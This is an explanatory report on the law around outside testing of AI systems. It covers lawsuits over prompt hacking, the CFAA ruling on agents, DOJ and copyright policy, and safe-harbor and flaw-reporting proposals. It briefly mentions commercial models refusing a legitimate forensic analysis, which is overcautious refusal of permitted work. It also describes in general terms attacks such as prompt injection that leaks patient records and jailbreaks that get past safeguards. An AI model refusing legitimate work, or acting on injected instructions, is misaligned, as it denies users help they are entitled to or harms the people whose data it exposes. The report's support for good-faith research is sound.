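Doximity announced its purchase of Pathway in August 2025, and OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway that October. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence did so without prejudice, so it could sue again, and planned to press the same allegations against Doximity. The Veracity case ended about a week later, when lawyers told the court in California that OpenEvidence and Veracity had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

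The Doximity case lasted another year and became more hostile. In September 2025, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss it. In November, two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to the case summary in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. By then the companies were suing each other. OpenEvidence and Doximity have since settled, as Hughes (2026) reported on October 20, 2026, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

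The OpenEvidence lawsuits ended in a withdrawal and two settlements, so the allegations remain unproven and the cases give testers no precedent on whether a hostile prompt can violate the CFAA.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and testers who use agents

An appeals court did rule in August 2026 on a related question, which is who accesses a website when an AI agent browses it for a user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out, reasoning that Amazon's refusal counted even when the account holder had agreed.

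The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the act applies to AI agents. The judges examined how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It concluded that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon.

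The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for browsing with an assistant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result and complained that big companies too often use the act to bully smaller ones.

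The ruling offers little protection to a tester who directs an agent at somebody else's chatbot. It protects the company that made the agent by treating the user as the one who gained access, and in a test the user is the tester. Anything that would be unauthorized if the tester typed it is still unauthorized when a program types it. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, raised the possibility that Amazon could sue the users next. The court noted that its decision didn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate users through terms of service.

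Cooley notes that the result might also differ if an AI company had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly. Many testing tools work this way, running on a security firm's own servers. Such a firm could hardly claim that it was only helping a user to browse, because it would be operating the tool and sending the traffic itself. If an agent visits a site that nobody told it to visit, a court would have to decide whether anyone accessed that site "intentionally". The Perplexity case gives little guidance on that, because the assistant went where its users sent it.

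The ruling offers even less guidance on hostile prompts. The court decided who had accessed Amazon's computers and didn't need to decide what would have made the access unauthorized. Because it was ruling on a preliminary injunction, it judged only whether Amazon was likely to win. Its decisions bind federal courts in nine western states. One part of the reasoning may still apply to chatbots under test. If an AI system is a tool and not a person, it presumably can't grant permission on its owner's behalf. A tester who gets a clinic's chatbot to "authorize" a look at the appointment records would be unwise to rely on that permission in court.

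### What carries over to good-faith research

Mullie and Pathway had a commercial reason to want the instructions, which affected every claim against them. A university researcher who found and reported a way to make a medical chatbot break its safety rules would look very different to a jury. The trade-secrets claim in particular would be much weaker against someone with no competing product. Obtaining information for commercial advantage can also turn a minor CFAA offense into a felony, a risk a researcher wouldn't normally face.

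Van Buren made a person's purpose largely irrelevant to whether they exceeded their access. The ruling favored a corrupt policeman because he was allowed to open the database he misused. By the same logic, good intentions are no defense for a researcher who opens a database they aren't allowed to open. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy tells prosecutors not to charge such a researcher, but it doesn't stop a company from suing.

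The dispute over Mullie's chat suggests some fairly easy precautions. A tester who can answer the question with the public version should use that and not open a professional account under false pretenses. If the professional version needs testing, a real clinician can register under their own name, which removes the allegation of impersonation but not the risk of breaking the terms. A tester who receives a letter telling them to stop should end the test, even if the letter's legal reasoning is weak, because Power lost by carrying on after such a letter.

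Recording both sides of the conversation is also useful. OpenEvidence's complaint quoted the prompts but left out the chatbot's replies, and Pathway Medical had to insist that the full transcripts would show it had received nothing sensitive. A researcher with a complete, time-stamped log could immediately show what they asked for and what they received.

Defending a lawsuit is still expensive. Pathway had two law firms, and the case ended eight months after OpenEvidence sued because a larger company had bought Pathway. A graduate student with the same arguments might well have given in after the first letter.

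## How governments protect good-faith testers, and where the protection stops

Legal protection most helps researchers who would otherwise give in after one lawyer's letter, as a graduate student might. The US Justice Department has a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, Belgium and Portugal have put defenses into their criminal law, and Britain has created a power to authorize one kind of test that would otherwise be a crime. Officials wrote most of these rules with software vulnerabilities in mind, so the rules may not cover testing for racial bias or bad medical advice.

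### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department revised its policy on when to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the hacking law that OpenEvidence used against its competitors. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines good-faith security research as work on a computer done "solely" to test for, look into or fix a "security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must also design the work to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or service, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

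The department added that some conduct people feared could be prosecuted under the act, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, would not by itself justify federal charges. Researchers who study discrimination open such accounts to see whether applicants with different names get different answers, and the same method works on a chatbot.

Under the policy, federal prosecutors "should decline prosecution" of good-faith research, but a researcher can't enforce this in court because the policy expressly creates no legal rights. The department can also change the policy, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could in principle prosecute a test that today's policy protects. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors. Most states have their own hacking laws, and the two testers in Iowa faced burglary charges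 under state law.

The Justice Department's revised policy on charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also doesn't prevent lawsuits. In *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Jenner & Block warned researchers that the revision had no effect on civil liability and wasn't a concrete assurance. A company represented by OpenEvidence's lawyers could sue a university researcher over conduct that the department had publicly promised not to prosecute.

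The policy's word "solely" is another weakness. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (Dissent, 2022) republished a response in which Andrew Crocker of the EFF put the word in quotation marks and argued that the policy did not go far enough. Few researchers have only one motive. An academic also wants a publication and a security firm also wants clients, and neither can be sure that a prosecutor would overlook this.

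### Whether bad medical advice is a security flaw

Some AI tests clearly fit the department's definition. If hidden text in a referral letter makes a clinic's assistant send out another patient's records, the assistant has a security flaw. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a poison probably qualifies too, since the tester has found a way around a safeguard.

A chatbot that gives the wrong insulin dose in reply to an ordinary question is harder to fit under the definition. The tester hasn't bypassed anything, and a patient could be hurt without any attacker being involved. The definition mentions safety only in describing how researchers must use their results, and they must still be looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A dangerous dosing error is arguably a vulnerability in the everyday sense, but that is much harder to argue for a symptom checker that rates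 women's chest pain as less serious than men's.

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, say this gap is general. Researchers test AI for discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and fake intimate images, but existing protections may not cover this work because it isn't necessarily a "security" or "safety" activity. Geiger and Chopra reported after the 2024 copyright decision that the Justice Department was exploring CFAA protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

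Many of these testers have probably committed no offense, so the gap matters less for them. Someone who asks a public chatbot 500 questions about insulin through their own account has not entered any off-limits part of a computer. The policy becomes important when the same person uses a false professional identity or returns after the company has told them to stop. A researcher looking for leaked records can then cite the policy, but one looking for dangerous advice has to hope that a prosecutor reads it generously. In medicine, the second researcher should have at least as much protection as the first, because bad advice can do at least as much harm as a leak.

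### The request for a copyright exemption

American copyright law has an anti-hacking rule, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Software is usually copyrighted, so the rule can affect people who don't want to copy anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research.

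For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into the biases of generative AI models. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the exemption would also have covered sharing the findings and techniques. Supporters soon asked to extend it to "trustworthiness" research generally, including work on discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful output. They included HackerOne, which runs programs that reward outsiders for finding flaws, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics. They argued that such research often involved getting around account requirements, limits on the number of requests, and the models' safeguards.

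AI researchers seeking an exemption from the DMCA's anti-hacking rules had some official support. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, favored an AI exemption modeled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

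Opponents thought the proposal was far too broad. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that it would apply to disc players that contain AI. A coalition of copyright owners objected, more persuasively, that contracts were stopping the research and that the Copyright Office could not excuse anyone from a contract.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register, largely agreed with the coalition. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she recommended refusing the exemption, although she considered the research important and probably lawful under copyright's fair-use rules. She reasoned that a company that dislikes a test could close the tester's account, limit how much access they buy or change the model halfway through, even if section 1201 didn't exist. In support, she cited the academics' own source, the paper by Longpre and colleagues, which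 concedes that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions. She also noted that the supporters' draft covered only research "with the authorization of the owner or operator", although a researcher with that authorization wouldn't need an exemption.

### Which techniques section 1201 does not reach

Perlmutter's other reason is more useful to testers. She concluded that the techniques they had described didn't appear to be circumvention at all.

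A researcher who loses an account might open another with a different credit card and phone number. Perlmutter accepted that a login system is a classic access control and that breaking into one could violate section 1201. But a person who enters valid credentials is using the login as designed, even if the company's terms forbid it. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question agree. In one of the decisions she cited, the court found no liability even for someone who misuses a password or uses "deceptive" methods. That decision would have helped Louis Mullie, whom OpenEvidence accused of registering with another clinician's number.

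Geiger and Chopra list two more techniques that the Office placed outside section 1201. One is bypassing rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. The other is using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails. They regard the outcome as good news with a drawback, since researchers got a clarification and not an exemption. Geiger was not a neutral observer, because he spoke for the Hacking Policy Council at the hearings, but the assessment seems right. An exemption would have come with conditions and expired after three years, whereas a tester has no conditions to meet if section 1201 doesn't apply.

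Courts may find the Office's clarification persuasive but don't have to adopt it, and OpenEvidence brought a circumvention claim against Pathway only four months later. The Office's reasoning also covers only AI systems that people use over the internet, because supporters had given evidence only about those. The security exemption may protect a researcher who breaks the encryption on a skin-cancer scanner and examines the model inside to find a way to hack the scanner. If the researcher does this to find out whether the scanner misses cancers on dark skin, Geiger and Chopra's reading suggests that they could still be liable.

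The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office announced on October 28, 2026, that it intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which has met opposition and needs new evidence. The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the new and contested requests into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit their first evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The Office stopped accepting petitions in August, so anyone who wants an AI exemption outside those ten classes will have to wait for the following round.

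### State laws on the most capable AI models

Security researchers increasingly use AI models as tools, for example to sort through scan results, so state regulation of those models matters to them. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, examined ten bills in seven states. It found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of them, including the four that had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York.

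None of the ten laws makes a researcher liable for anything. They require large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, and most include cyberattacks among the risks. The California law and those modeled on it apply to events with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test causes.

The reviewers worry about how developers will comply. A company that must plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks has one more reason to block any request that looks like hacking, and its filter can't detect whether the user has a signed contract. The reviewers acknowledge that this is an inference and that companies had such filters before the bills. The filters do hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models blocked its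 first attempts to analyze the evidence, and its staff switched to a model running on their own machines.

Small differences in wording could determine whether a law treats a good-faith test as a cyberattack. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention permission. California's law and similar laws cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a tester directing each step but may include an automated scanner running overnight. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization and that impairs data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack under that law, though a developer may still block one.

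The reviewers want other states to copy Connecticut's definition. They also propose a sentence clarifying that the law doesn't require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test. The sentence would be easy for legislators to add and would give a developer's lawyers text to cite. But it would help only people who already have permission. It wouldn't help someone who tests a clinic's chatbot uninvited, and uninvited testers already have the least protection. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, could override many of these state rules, and it has no provision for security research either.

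### Britain's authorized testers

Some tests are crimes because of what the system produces, even if the company permits them. British law prohibits making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. As DIGIT reported, this kept developers from testing whether their own models could produce such images, so the images could be removed only after somebody had created them.

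In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to a pending crime bill that would allow such testing. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described a scheme that would let technology firms and child-safety charities become "authorised testers" and check models before release. Ministers would choose the testers, according to MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025), which gave the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as an example. The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on April 29, 2026.

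According to the government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the "Technology Testing Defence" lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organizations to possess abuse-image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the generators can do in order to prevent crime. The act does not itself give every developer or charity a right to test, so an organization needs the minister's permission before it starts, even if it is acting in good faith.

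That permission matters more because the same act creates a new offense. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who makes, possesses or supplies a tool made or adapted for creating abuse images can go to prison for up to five years. The official text lists the section as not yet in force. The section provides defenses for the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who proves they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An independent researcher could try to use the crime-prevention defense, but only after being charged.

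Restricting this kind of test to chosen organizations seems justified, because the output is itself harmful and a general research exception would give offenders an excuse. The emphasis on testing before release is less satisfactory, because a provider can change a model or its filters months after launch. The scheme will be much more useful if ministers also let testers retest products after release.

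American testers have no comparable arrangement under federal law. The federal ban on possessing abuse images has a narrow defense for a person who has fewer than three and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That may help someone who stumbles on an image, but not a tester who sets out to learn how often a model will make one. The Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't help either, because it covers only charges of unlawful computer access. In the copyright proceeding, the Hacking Policy Council cited getting a model to produce synthetic abuse material as an example of the research it had in mind. That test would have remained a crime even if the Copyright Office had granted the council's entire request.

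### Defenses written into the law

Belgium and Portugal protect security researchers more firmly than the United States does. In both countries, a researcher who meets certain conditions commits no punishable hacking offense, so their protection doesn't depend on a prosecutor choosing not to charge them. Belgium introduced its rule in 2023 and moved it into a cybersecurity law in 2024. Portugal added its rule to its Cybercrime Law in December 2025.

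| | Belgium | Portugal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or cause harm | Only to find vulnerabilities and improve security, with no gain beyond normal pay |
| Limits on the test | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Only what is necessary, with no denial-of-service attacks, phishing, social engineering, password theft or deliberate changes to data |
| Reporting | A first notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours, and a full one within 72 | Immediately, to the owner and the national cybersecurity center |
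| Afterwards | No publication without the center's consent | Delete the data collected within ten days of the repair |

These conditions are clear enough for a researcher to follow, but they don't suit AI systems particularly well. Portugal's ban on social engineering presumably concerns tricking people, although jailbreaks often use the same tricks on a model. Its ban on changing data would rightly rule out planting a hidden instruction in a live patient record. Belgium's rule on publication is a poor fit for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

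Like the American rules, both laws are limited in subject matter. The EU directive behind them defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit. Prompt injection fits that definition well, but a chatbot's ordinary mistakes about drug doses do not.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no such defense. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they respect certain safeguards. The testing power in the crime act is no substitute because it deals with illegal images, not unauthorized access.

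### The EU's rule against retaliation

None of these defenses stops a company from closing a researcher's account, the problem Perlmutter said a copyright exemption could not solve. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses this problem. The code is voluntary, but AI companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk".

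Under that chapter, companies agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing what they find. This would rule out suing an evaluator and, presumably, suspending their account.

In return, the evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. If they come across personal data, they may collect only what they need and must delete it as soon as the law allows. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. For flaws where no complete fix is expected soon, that limit is much better than Belgium's open-ended wait for consent.

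Meta declined to sign the code. The code's promise protects evaluators to whom a company gives access, so someone who was turned down or never applied would have trouble relying on it. The promise also binds only model providers. If a researcher tests a hospital's chatbot, the hospital or the software firm that built the chatbot could still sue, even if the model provider has promised not to.

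## Proposals for a safe harbor from AI companies, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, more than a year before the EU code, 23 researchers asked AI companies to make much the same promise voluntarily. They wanted developers to commit not to sue outsiders or close their accounts for testing AI systems in good faith. In 2025 Shayne Longpre, the group's lead author, proposed a plan for reporting flaws. In January 2026 the testing company HackerOne published a short statement that companies can use to make part of the promise.

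### What seven developers allowed in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published rules for seven developers' main AI systems. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited most of this testing because checking whether a chatbot will write hate speech, for example, means asking for output that the terms forbid. The researchers also looked for exceptions to these terms and for any recourse users had after a company blocked a prompt or restricted an account.

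| Developer | Protection for outside testers | Reasons given for blocking a prompt | Appeals process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Security research, "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research | Little or none | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Little or none | No |
| Meta | Security research only, including some leaks of training data | Little or none | No |
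| Cohere | Permission to stress-test, with no legal promise | Little or none | No |
| Google | None | General reasons | No |
| Inflection | None | General reasons | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Little or none | Yes |

OpenAI had only recently extended its protection beyond security research, after reading a draft of the paper. The promises to security researchers dealt with matters such as unauthorized account access, so they did not cover testing for dangerous medical advice. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise gives researchers little assurance before they start a test, because the company can decide after seeing the results.

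The group knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney warned in its terms that if people knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

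It is hard to tell how common such suspensions were. The paper withholds most of the details to protect researchers' anonymity, and it draws on informal conversations with other researchers, which leave out anyone the rules had already scared off. It reports that researchers favored Meta's models, which people can download and test without an account, and OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. Some also chose milder tests, such as tests of text instead of images. If that pattern was widespread, the systems with the strictest owners got the least outside testing.

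### No lawsuit and no account ban

A *legal safe harbor*, as the group defined it, is a promise not to sue. The company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under the copyright law's anti-hacking rule, and waive any of its own terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make known that the researcher had acted in good faith. These protections would cover only researchers who followed the company's published rules for testers. A researcher might eventually have to prove in court that they had followed the rules, but the company could not be the only judge of whether they had. The promise would cover civil lawsuits, which the Justice Department's 2022 policy does not. It could not prevent a criminal prosecution, which Longpre and colleagues advised governments to address separately.

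A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to suspend or otherwise penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the same authors wrote that it should also remove limits on the number of requests. This promise is harder to keep, because a company can't tell from a request for a poison recipe alone whether the sender is a researcher or intends to poison someone. The authors suggested two ways to distinguish them.

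One proposal is to let trusted outsiders, such as universities, vet researchers in advance. A university would give access keys to people it had approved and would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Because a company could still choose only friendly partners, "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers, help select the partners.

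The other way is to review suspensions afterwards. Researchers would register their names, access key, topic and timetable before starting. When the company's filters flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if there was none. Otherwise, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the forbidden prompts fitted the stated plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If the company still had doubts, it could suspend the account but would have to explain why to the institution or the supervisor, and the researcher could appeal.

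This procedure seems workable for a university laboratory, but it would have done little to help Southen, an artist with no research institution supporting him.

In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting or degrading the service for other users. If a flaw exposed someone else's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy of the data. The duty to delete conflicts with the advice to keep a complete log in case of a lawsuit, though a log with that person's details blacked out would probably satisfy both.

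### How companies responded

In June 2024, three of the authors took the matter to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief published that February, found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

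*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a much larger survey published that September, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Safe-harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Roughly one in five of all 264 companies therefore had such a clause, and it may not cover every kind of AI flaw. The survey excluded businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website, so it does not show how a typical clinic would treat a report.

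Piao and colleagues found 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three of which accepted reports of them. Google said it refused such reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and a full remedy may be infeasible. Those are fair reasons not to pay a reward, but poor reasons to sue the person who reports the jailbreak or close their account. A company could easily decline to pay for a type of report and still protect whoever sends it.

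Public pressure on this point has increased a little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 questions about their openness, and one is now whether a developer discloses "its policy for legal action against external evaluators conducting good-faith research". Under that wording, a developer could presumably earn credit for disclosing any policy, even one of suing all such evaluators.

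### Why telling one company is not enough

Even a researcher with no fear of a lawsuit has to work out whom to tell about a flaw. Suppose a tester finds that a certain phrasing makes an online pharmacy's chatbot leave out its warning about overdoses. She tells the pharmacy, which adds a line to the chatbot's hidden instructions. But the pharmacy rents its model from a provider, and the fault may lie in how the provider trained it. If so, other companies that rent the model may well have the same problem and haven't been told about it.

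She could tell the provider too. The provider might retrain the model or add a filter, but this would help only customers who use the latest version on its servers, not those who stay on an older version or run a downloaded copy themselves.

Other providers' models may have the flaw too. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that flaws often transfer between similar systems. Developers train their models on overlapping text from the web and use similar methods, so a phrasing that gets past one company's training has a decent chance of getting past another's.

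When the pharmacy or the provider announces the first repair, it can put unrepaired chatbots at greater risk, because anybody can then try the phrasing on them. The tester can't warn all of their owners beforehand, because companies often build these models into products without telling the public.

Longpre and Appel say that many researchers report nothing or tell just one developer. Telling several developers may not be enough. Piao and colleagues recall that Boucher and colleagues got little response when they reported that a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding worked as an attack on various commercial language models. Most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

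### A standard report and a center to pass it on

Longpre and Appel were summarizing *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. Its authors designed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, so that a company could act on a report without a long correspondence. For the pharmacy's chatbot, a completed form might look like this:

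| What the form asks for | Imaginary entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | The pharmacy's chatbot, with the model version if known |
| Time | March 3, 2:10 p.m. to 4:30 p.m. |
| Description | Leaves out the overdose warning |
| How to reproduce it | The exact wording and the steps before it |
| Policy violated | The provider's rule against unsafe medical advice |
| Tags for setting priorities | Health, physical injury, may affect other models |
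| How often it happens | 12 times in 400 attempts |

Ordinary software reports usually lack the last entry. A company that receives this form knows to expect about three failures in a hundred attempts if its own system has the same flaw. Without that figure, its engineers might try the phrasing ten times, see ten correct answers and close the case.

The paper also includes legal language that companies can adopt. Longpre and Appel describe a commitment under which a provider should refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules for testers. This is a little firmer than the 2024 version, which expected researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court, because the company now has to point to a broken rule.

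They also recommend *flaw bounties*. Many companies already pay "bug bounties" for reports of security weaknesses, and flaw bounties would extend these rewards to safety and trustworthiness problems, such as the missing overdose warning. Companies should also have a reporting system that lets people report flaws anonymously and stay in touch while engineers reproduce and repair them. Many companies offer only an email address, which works poorly for both anonymous reporting and follow-up.

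The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Testers would send it one report, and its staff would identify the affected data suppliers, system developers and model hosts and forward the report to them. The pharmacy's tester would no longer have to guess which companies use the model.

Such a center would hold a collection of unrepaired flaws, which would attract criminals. Each additional recipient would also make an early leak more likely, and Longpre and Appel acknowledge that revealing a flaw before it is repaired is riskier when several systems share it. The center would probably have to tell a few large providers first and the many small deployers later, even though the deployers are closest to the people at risk.

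The law may not protect everything the center passes on. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, a 2015 act broadly protected organizations from liability when they shared information for cybersecurity purposes. A report of leaked patient records would seem to qualify, but a report of biased medical advice might not.

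### HackerOne's statement

HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. The company sells bug-bounty programs, AI red teaming and other testing services, so it earns more when more companies invite tests. It had pressed the Justice Department to explain how the 2022 charging policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

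HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* adapts the Justice Department's definition of good faith and usefully widens it. The statement covers research into "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which includes bad medical advice, and drops the troublesome word "solely". The other conditions are much the same.

A company that adopts the statement makes three promises. It exempts good-faith research, "on a limited basis", from any conflicting restriction in its terms. It will not sue researchers or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. And if someone else brings legal action, it will take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information. That could be valuable evidence, but the company doesn't promise to pay for a lawyer.

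The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition, including withholding findings until somebody pays, doing unnecessary damage, extracting sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product. OpenEvidence accused its rivals of trying to do the last of these, so the statement would probably not have protected them if the accusation was true.

Some of the limits are less obvious. The protection applies to research that someone reports "while this program is active", so a tester whose three-month study outlasts the program can't be sure of being protected, although HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, tells companies not to withdraw protection retroactively. Adopting the statement also doesn't change which systems a company lets people test. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions either. A researcher could argue that a company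 can't exempt a test from its terms and then close the researcher's account over it, but that argument is much weaker than an explicit promise.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, which covers traditional security research, by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that opt in get a badge on their HackerOne page, though there seems to be no public list of them. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence as customers, but that doesn't show that any of them has adopted the AI version.

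### Objections to safe harbors

Companies worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person actually did, so somebody who broke the law or the testing rules could not claim it afterwards. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because lawsuits always come afterwards, but a weaker one for account bans, which are partly meant to stop harm in progress. If a model gives a poisoner a working recipe, denying the poisoner protection later does not prevent the poisoning. Requiring advance registration for the most dangerous topics, but not for questions about insulin doses, would meet most of this concern. They conceded that the trade-off needed more empirical study.

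People also disagree about who should decide what counts as good faith. HackerOne tells its customers to settle the question with the researcher and, if they can't agree, to look to best practices and standards. That works tolerably for traditional security, where the practices are decades old. In AI testing, Longpre and colleagues found that researchers' ideas of what was acceptable varied widely, even on whether to warn a company before publishing. HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle disputes, so a dispute the two sides can't resolve would end up in court, an expense that a safe harbor is supposed to spare people. Having both sides agree on an arbitrator would be a cheap improvement.

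A harder problem is that a company cannot waive anyone else's rights. Under HackerOne's statement, third parties "are not bound". If a clinic adopts it and a tester jailbreaks the clinic's chatbot, the company that provides the model has promised nothing and could still sue the tester or cut off the clinic. The statement covers systems that the adopter owns or controls, and it is unclear whether a clinic controls a model it rents. The testers in Iowa faced a similar problem when the county sheriff did not accept their letter from the state courts. Wider adoption would help, since a tester with promises from both the clinic and the provider would face much less risk. Until then, the clinic should get the provider's consent before inviting testers.

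Finally, companies can point out that they already run access programs for researchers. Longpre and colleagues called these programs laudable, and the programs offer free credits and deeper access to the model, which a safe harbor can't. But the companies choose who gets in and often don't tell applicants that they were rejected. CyberScoop reported that some members of OpenAI's network of outside testers work as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI can decide which of them to use. Such a program suits a specialist whom the company already wants to hear from, but it doesn't help a pharmacist who notices a dangerous answer on an ordinary account and wants to try the question another fifty times before reporting it.

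## What AI companies allow outside testers to do

Outside testers can report a chatbot's dangerous answers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, but they probably won't be paid. The companies' public bounties mostly reward conventional security bugs and attacks in which one person uses an AI system against another person.

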